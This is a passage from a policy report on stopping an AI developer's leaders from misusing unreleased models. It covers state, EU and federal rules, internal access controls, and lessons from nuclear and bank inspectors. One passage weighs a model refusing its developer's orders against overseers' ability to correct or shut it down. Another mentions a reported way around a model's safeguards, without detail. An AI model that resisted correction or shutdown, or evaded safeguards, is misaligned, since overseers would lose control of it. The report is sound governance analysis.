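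California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineers if they reported share trading that they reasonably believed was illegal. Capability hoarding is harder to report because it may not break any law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary laws protecting people who report violations did not cover the risks that worried them, which were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

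The EU's directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but how much it would help someone employed in San Francisco is less clear. New York's general whistleblower law also covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but secret lobbying would rarely qualify. A better rule for leadership misuse would protect any employee or contractor who reports that a senior person has used a model outside the company's written rules, even if the use was legal.

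### Federal access and voluntary promises

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

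The order's trigger is still release, so the 30 days never begin for a model that its developer doesn't plan to release. Government action under this system could even widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, because a company forced to withdraw a model from customers may still let its own leaders use it. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't easily find out what the government asks about internal use.

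On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the signatories announced no way to enforce it.

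The companies have since accepted deadlines. By December 31, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards must be in place, and each company aims to have held a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

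These dates do not depend on a release or a deal, which is an advantage over a veto. Much depends, however, on what the auditors look for. Duball describes controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking other systems. An auditor checking those controls might find nothing wrong with a model that obeys a dishonest executive. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to require independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

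### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals for regulating the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the developer's work. The approval requirement would do little to stop leaders from misusing a model they had not released. It would also give a company that wanted to withhold a model a plausible excuse, since outsiders could not easily tell whether the company or the regulator was causing the delay.

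**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest on internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment. At Halden, evaluators would have arrived before the 400 researchers got access in January. They would not automatically have learned about the chief executive's account in February, because they would have been testing what the model can do rather than checking who used it. But evaluators who work in the building every day are more likely to hear about such an account than an agency that reads a quarterly summary.

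The act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of its work. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a rule would also help against misuse by leaders, because it would keep people in jobs where they might notice a secret loyalty. The act's liability rules would help less, because they would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against others, and a leader who misuses a model intends the result.

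*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines legislation that includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. The text is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that period.

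**The FRONTIER Act** prescribes the least. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The bill's June draft would have had these organisations audit developers for critical safety incidents, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that such audits could expose trade secrets. How well the audits would guard against misuse by a developer's own leaders would depend on whether the auditors could read the access register and the log of privileged use.

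### Rules about who may use what

Laws inform outsiders, usually some time after the event. A developer's internal rules can stop misuse when someone attempts it, but the people they restrain can often repeal them.

**Approval by several people.** Halden could require three people to approve any use of an unrestricted model. If each independently refused an improper request 30 percent of the time, one approver would let it through 70 percent of the time, and all three would do so about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). But if all three owe their jobs to the chief executive, they may well give in together, and the figure could stay near 70 percent. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a foundation appointee.

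Safety researchers need unrestricted models for much of their ordinary work, so approving every session would waste a lot of time. The approvers could instead authorise a named project for 90 days. Unless the charter, a contract or a law required this procedure, the chief executive could abolish it alone.

Banks use **separation of duties**, so the trader who makes a deal can't also confirm it. At Halden, the same two engineers created the chief executive's account and left out the logging. If a different team had controlled the logs, the chief executive would have needed its help as well. A third team could review the sessions. The separation works only while each team can refuse independently, and one executive may soon direct AI agents that do all three jobs. Leaders can also normally undo the separation by reorganising the company, because the board leaves that to them.

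Halden could adopt written rules that list the permitted internal uses of an unrestricted model, such as safety testing, and ban its use for lobbying, share trading or research into named critics. The ban would give an engineer a clear reason to refuse a prohibited request and a reviewer specific uses to look for.

Leaders can usually rewrite such a policy, unless it is part of a document that an ownership veto protects, such as OpenAI's Corporate Governance Guidelines. SB 53 offers another safeguard, because a company that puts internal access rules in its safety framework must follow them. Leaders could still repeal the rules alone, but the company would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The requirement to follow the rules may cover only those that address catastrophic risk, since that is the framework's purpose, so a ban on share trading might have no legal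 force there.

**Sharing capabilities with outsiders.** Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent parties access to a developer's capabilities, which is the most direct way to keep a small group from hoarding them. Halden could promise three outside bodies, perhaps a government institute, a university and a security organisation, access to each model within two months of its first internal use. At METR's doubling rate, insiders' models would then handle tasks only about 1.5 times as long as these bodies' models could, even if the public waited a year for access.

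More copies and users also create more chances for theft and misuse. The outside bodies could use the model on Halden's computers without receiving the weights, and access to a dangerous model might need to be limited to fewer users. Under SB 53, access whose main purpose is to evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so it would not make the release report due earlier. Leaders can cancel a voluntary sharing programme at any time, but ending one required by contract would mean breaking a promise to outside bodies that would notice at once.

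Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a public statement of how its Claude models should think and act, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person relies on secrecy. Soldiers and officials can check a dictator by refusing orders, and Claude's refusal is meant to preserve some of that check if AI does their work.

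An ordinary model might refuse to help a chief executive with blackmail, but an unrestricted model would not. Even an ordinary model would be less likely to refuse a request that looks like lobbying, and a leader could divide a suspicious plan into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

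A model that refuses its developer's orders might also be harder to correct when it is wrong. Anthropic's constitution is meant to avoid this by letting Claude decline to take part while forbidding it to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. That seems a reasonable compromise, since refusing to write a blackmail letter doesn't prevent anyone from retraining the model. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Anthropic's leaders could change the published document openly, or leave it as it is and train a private version of the model differently. The private training would be revealed only if someone independent could read the change history.

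### What directors already owe

Delaware already imposes a duty of oversight on directors, which courts call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal violations and other central risks to their attention, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Poor judgment alone does not breach the duty. The Caremark court called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

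Plaintiffs do sometimes get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, although food was the company's only business. By analogy, an AI developer's directors might face a similar suit if they never asked about model safety. In the McDonald's litigation of 2023, Laster held that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

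These cases add little protection against Halden's chief executive. A board can satisfy the duty with a safety committee and quarterly reports, even if the reports never mention private use of models. A stockholder has to discover the failure, obtain board papers and plead facts that suggest bad faith. Any damages come after the harm and usually go to the company. The duty also does not require directors to share a model with outsiders or release it sooner, so it does little to prevent capability hoarding.

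Directors' duty of oversight may become more useful as lawmakers impose specific duties on developers. Directors who know that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries must make some effort to see that the company sends honest ones. If a law required a log of every privileged session, a board that never checked whether the log existed would be much easier to sue.

The table compares the instruments. "Leaders" means the developer's executives and the directors who side with them.

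| Instrument | Private use of models | Secret internal deployment | Capability hoarding | Can leaders repeal it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Little, unless it creates a catastrophic risk | Some, through confidential summaries | None | No, but they write the framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Little | Some, if the model is meant for the EU market | None | No, but they can leave the code |
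| June 2026 order | None | None | None; may lengthen the wait | They can decline in principle |
| September 2026 accord | Depends on the auditor's task | Depends on the auditor's task | None | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (not enacted) | Little | Little | None; may lengthen the wait | No |
| SAFE AI Act (not enacted) | Some, through evaluators on site | Strong | Some, through limits on growth | No |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | Depends on auditors' access | Depends on auditors' access | None | No |
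| Approval by several people | Strong if one approver is independent | Some | None | Yes, unless a charter, contract or law requires it |
| Separation of duties | Strong while teams can refuse | Some | None | Yes, usually by reorganising |
| Written rules for internal use | Some | Some | None | Yes, unless a veto protects them |
| Sharing with outside parties | Little | Strong for models it includes | Strong | Yes, unless a contract requires it |
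| Rules that bind the model | Some, but not for unrestricted models | Little | None | Yes |
| Directors' duty of oversight | Little, and after the event | Little | None | No |

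## Who should hold the oversight powers, and how those powers can be misused

Anyone who can read a developer's logs and order it to stop has power that they could misuse. A chief executive would struggle to intimidate a president, but a president may want the best models for an election campaign or a war. A small foundation is less likely to abuse what it learns, but a large company may find the foundation easy to ignore.

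### Five possible holders

| Holder | Independence from the developer's leaders | Technical skill | Speed | Power to stop conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or president | High, unless the leaders are allies or donors | Borrowed from agencies | Hours or days | Strong, sometimes on uncertain legal authority |
| Independent regulator | Fairly high, but industry and politicians can wear it down | High if it can pay enough | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Strong within its statute |
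| Foundation or trust | Depends on who sits on its board | Low unless it hires staff | Days | Only what its contracts and shares allow |
| Court-appointed monitor | High | High in a narrow field | Slow to arrive, quick once inside | None alone, but the judge can give orders |
| Several together | High if different people appoint them | Can be pooled | Slow, unless one can act alone at first | Strong |

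Presidents and ministers can act fastest. Howard Lutnick blocked the halt at Granite City within weeks and without going to court. But politicians want campaign money and good economic news, and a large AI developer can help with both.

A foundation doesn't have to win elections, but the developer's leaders may also run it, as the overlap between OpenAI's two boards shows. A foundation also can't fine anyone or search an office, so it has to ask a court for help if the company resists.

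A court-appointed monitor reports to a judge, whom the company cannot dismiss, but a court normally appoints one only after someone has proved misconduct. A federal judge appointed a monitor for Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to the monitor's rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview its executives and directors, and appealed without success. At Halden, a court would have appointed a monitor only after the chief executive's misuse had come to light some other way.

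### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, and watch tests and repairs. The plant's owner cannot dismiss them, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down.

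Routine inspection of a typical site with two reactors takes only 2,012 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time work, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Reading every session that Halden's senior people hold with unrestricted models would take about 1,200 hours a year, so one full-time reviewer could do it.

The safety record is good. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency shutdowns are about half as common as they were in the programme's first five years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025. The improvement isn't all due to the inspectors, because the NRC also credits better maintenance and changes to the plants. There are no uninspected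 plants for comparison.

The NRC's independence has limits. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause. A month earlier the president had ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners, and a 2024 law already required it to look for efficiencies. In March 2026 the commissioners voted to scale back the oversight programme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says this and other changes cut routine inspection by 38 percent. That would leave roughly 1,250 hours at the typical site, which keeps both its resident inspectors.

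The cut may be reasonable for an industry whose results have improved for 25 years. An AI developer has no comparable record, but its leaders could ask a friendly president for the same cut.

Inspectors also need to maintain their technical skills. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) found that the agency's cybersecurity inspections had unclear guidance and that expectations for keeping inspectors' training current were poorly defined. AI changes much faster than reactors do, so an AI inspector's training would go out of date sooner.

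### How inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of this system came to light in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and left behind boric acid, which ate a hole four inches by five in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole was six inches deep and reached the stainless-steel lining, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An NRC team found that evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998.

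A resident inspector had seen some of that evidence during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, includes a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid that the inspector saw. The NRC had also let the plant postpone the inspection that eventually exposed the hole.

An investigation concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the owner for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for failing to combine information it already had, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The owner paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million in a Justice Department settlement, and the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009.

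The NRC had access to the plant and the power to shut it down, but its staff did not recognise the significance of what they saw. An inspector at Halden could likewise notice the chief executive's unlogged account in February and accept the explanation about confidential legal advice. Inspectors therefore need a list of warning signs they must report even when the company has a plausible explanation. They also need an off-site colleague to compare reports from several developers, because someone who works in one company every day may stop finding its habits odd.

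### Bank examiners and national security monitors

US bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. Examiners can see almost any record, and their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to change its practices. In 2012 about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, The New York Times reported, but none worked in the investment office whose trades lost the bank about $6.2 billion that year. An AI inspector with a desk among the product engineers could similarly miss a small team that answers only to the chief executive.

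Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Regulators have sometimes been tougher. After the fake-accounts scandal at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion from 2018 to 2025. Regulators can impose a limit like this without proving what any one executive intended, and it costs the company more every year.

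The third model is the US review of foreign investment, in which a committee of federal agencies can approve a foreign purchase of a US company on condition that the company signs a national security agreement. The agreement may require a monitor, a security officer or a director whom the government approves, usually at the company's expense. At the end of 2023 the committee was overseeing nearly 250 agreements and sets of conditions. These arrangements resemble the bargains in which a veto holder consents in exchange for inspections.

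These agreements still depend heavily on what the company reports. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which has a German parent, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and failing to report some of the incidents promptly. The penalty was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's yearly revenue and came about three years after the events.

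### A government that wants the models for itself

The main objection to continuous oversight is that a government could use it to take over what it is supposed to guard. A veto over mergers gives a president only an occasional chance to bargain, but an inspector with permanent access learns which unrestricted models exist, what they can do, and which staff can run them. A president could use that knowledge to demand a hacking tool or records of a political opponent's chatbot conversations.

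An inspector's findings could also be used for blackmail. Suppose a federal inspector discovers that Halden's chief executive has been trading shares on a model's advice. An honest government would stop the trading, but a dishonest one could offer to stay silent in return for private use of the model. Oversight meant to restrain both the executive and the government would then have led them to collude.

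Control over releases creates similar leverage. A company earns nothing from a new model until the government allows its release, so officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety, as the James Madison Institute warns.

#### The order of June 12, 2026

The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models shows that a government can act quickly and with little explanation. Anthropic received the letter containing the order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

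Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own.

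Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the directive's likely legal authority. The Commerce Department often uses private letters under that law to restrict particular chip sales, but it had never issued such a broad order. Commerce ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had changed to prompt the decision.

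Critics suspected a motive other than safety. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the shutdown arbitrary and linked it to that dispute, which matters here because it was about what the government itself could do with the models. But no public evidence shows that officials issued the June order to get the models for themselves. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is highly critical, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

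The government did not need a share in Anthropic or an inspector inside it to issue the order. Supporters of oversight can argue that an inspector with technical access might have prevented a mistake, for example by checking that afternoon whether other models could find the same flaws. Opponents can answer that a government willing to act on so little explanation should not get more access. Both are reasonable, and which is better depends on whether the inspector could contradict the officials who wanted the order.

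#### The unpublished testing framework

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, its legal basis and the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get access.

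On October 30 the government refused to release any of 30 records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release, citing national security and commercial secrecy, among other grounds. The Information reported that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies identifying the partners cleared for early access.

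Some of this secrecy may be justified, since the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists, but it makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, the government would be helping to create the kind of gap between insiders and outsiders that oversight should prevent.

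### The case against public stakes, and the replies

In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that a government that profits when AI companies grow will want to relax rules, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, those stakes have not made the companies greener, and the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy.

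They would tax AI companies, for instance on the energy their data centres use, and fund a public model to compete with private ones. Their example is Switzerland's Apertus, which public institutions built. They accept that it cannot match the leading American models in performance, but it is much more transparent.

Supporters of an ownership veto can reply that a golden share needn't pay dividends or rise in value with the company, so a government holding only that share would have no investment to protect. Taxes don't fully remove the conflict of interest either, because a government that taxes data centres' energy use collects more when they use more. A good enough public model could limit capability hoarding by giving outsiders an alternative to private models, but it wouldn't show how a private developer's leaders use their own models.

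The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to government influence itself. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that public ownership would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and uses of AI deserve support.

A second R Street Institute analysis offers examples from Europe. Deutsche Telekom, partly owned by the German state, protected its old copper network while other countries built faster broadband. When production of Airbus's A380 ran more than two years late, French and German leaders negotiated over which country would lose jobs. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent so it could defeat a proposal that would have limited its own voting power.

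The analysis also cites the veto over Granite City. Its most serious point is that AI produces text and advice that people use to form their opinions, so a government with influence over a developer could shape what the public believes.

The European cases are weaker evidence against a narrow veto than the U.S. Steel case. Germany and France held ordinary shares with broad voting power, and R Street itself accepts that Airbus became a real competitor to Boeing. In the U.S. Steel case, the government gave itself a long list of powers and used one to protect jobs. A veto limited to mergers would not let a minister rewrite a model's answers. The concern about speech also applies to an inspector who can delay a release, even without a share.

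R Street prefers broad taxes and general regulation. But the June order shows that a government can already put great pressure on a developer without owning a stake, and refusing to create a golden share would leave that power in place. Supporters can argue that a statute listing what an overseer may do, and to whom it must explain itself, would be safer than private letters. That depends on the statute's limits and on whether Congress also restricted the older powers. If it didn't, a president could ignore the new procedure and send another letter.

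### Separating the power to see from the power to stop

One way to limit the misuse of oversight is to give the power to inspect and the power to block to different bodies. An inspectorate could read the logs and registers but not block a release. A regulator or judge could order a company to stop what it was doing, but would see only the evidence that the inspectorate, the company or a whistleblower submitted. A president who wanted to use oversight to get a model would then need both bodies to cooperate.

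Suppose each of the two bodies has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse it. If the chances are independent, both are captured only 1 percent of the time. But separation also makes genuine cases more likely to be mishandled. If each body handles a genuine case properly 90 percent of the time, both do so only 81 percent of the time. These figures also depend on different people choosing the two bodies. If one president appoints the heads of both, the chance that both are captured could be close to 10 percent.

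Neither oversight body should be able to take the model. The law could forbid both bodies to copy weights, to run a model except for testing, or to pass what they learn to military, intelligence or campaign staff. The developer's tamper-evident log should also record the inspectors' activity, so that a second body can check what the inspectors opened.

At Halden, this might have worked as follows. In February an inspector notices that the chief executive has an unrestricted model with no logging. The inspector can freeze that one account for 72 hours and order the company to preserve its records, but cannot restrict the rest of the business, so customers keep their service throughout. The inspector also reports the finding to the foundation, a state attorney general and a federal regulator. Within the 72 hours, a judge hears both sides and decides whether the freeze should continue.

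**Sending reports to more than one body** makes it harder to suppress a finding. The recipients should answer to different people, and at least one should be outside the federal government. A foreign institute could also receive reports, but it is unclear whether the White House framework would allow this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing models with foreign governments among the points that the framework's unpublished text leaves unresolved.

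**Fixed terms** guard against capture by the staff being inspected and by whoever controls reappointment. NRC resident inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which limits how close they become to its staff. The rule needs to be applied consistently, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance about inspectors' postings and objectivity. For the head of an inspectorate, a single seven-year term would outlast any one presidential term and remove the temptation to seek reappointment. Hanson's dismissal shows that a fixed term may not protect a federal official, so an inspector employed by a foundation under a contract could be safer from the president, though perhaps not from the foundation.

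Publishing the reasons for each order would let outsiders compare cases. A rule could require an agency that blocks a model to publish, within a week, the danger it found, the law it relied on and what the company must do to end the order. Technical details that would help attackers could go in a confidential annex for the judge. Under this rule, the public would have learned the stated reason for the June order while the models were still unavailable.

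**Court review** has to be quick. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a hearing after a month would have come too late. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it required film censors to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

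The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to override an order. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI sees a case for a congressional check on major government uses of AI, similar to the Senate's confirmation of the most senior officials, because a single AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. Such a check would give a president less reason to extract a model through an inspector, although it would not catch secret use.

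### The security cost of letting more people in

Giving more people access gives foreign spies more people to bribe or deceive. Suppose each of Halden's 400 researchers has a 0.1 percent chance a year of leaking something serious. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 33.0 percent. Ten inspectors with the same individual risk would raise it to 33.6 percent, so they would add little risk at a company of that size. They would add much more to the risk for a secret that only five people know.

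The inspectors may also be unusually attractive targets, because an inspectorate that covers five developers would hold information about the weaknesses of all of them and send reports to offices with weaker security than the developers' own. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main bank regulators, disclosed that hackers had broken into its email and read sensitive information about banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly responded by limiting the information they sent it electronically. A breach can therefore weaken oversight as well as expose the companies.

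Inspectors can reduce the risk of leaks by reading full logs only on the developer's premises and sending out short findings that omit the details of a safeguard's weaknesses. Barring inspectors from working for a competitor of the developer for two years after they leave would protect trade secrets. It would also make inspectors harder to hire, because the people best able to understand the logs are also the people AI developers most want to employ.
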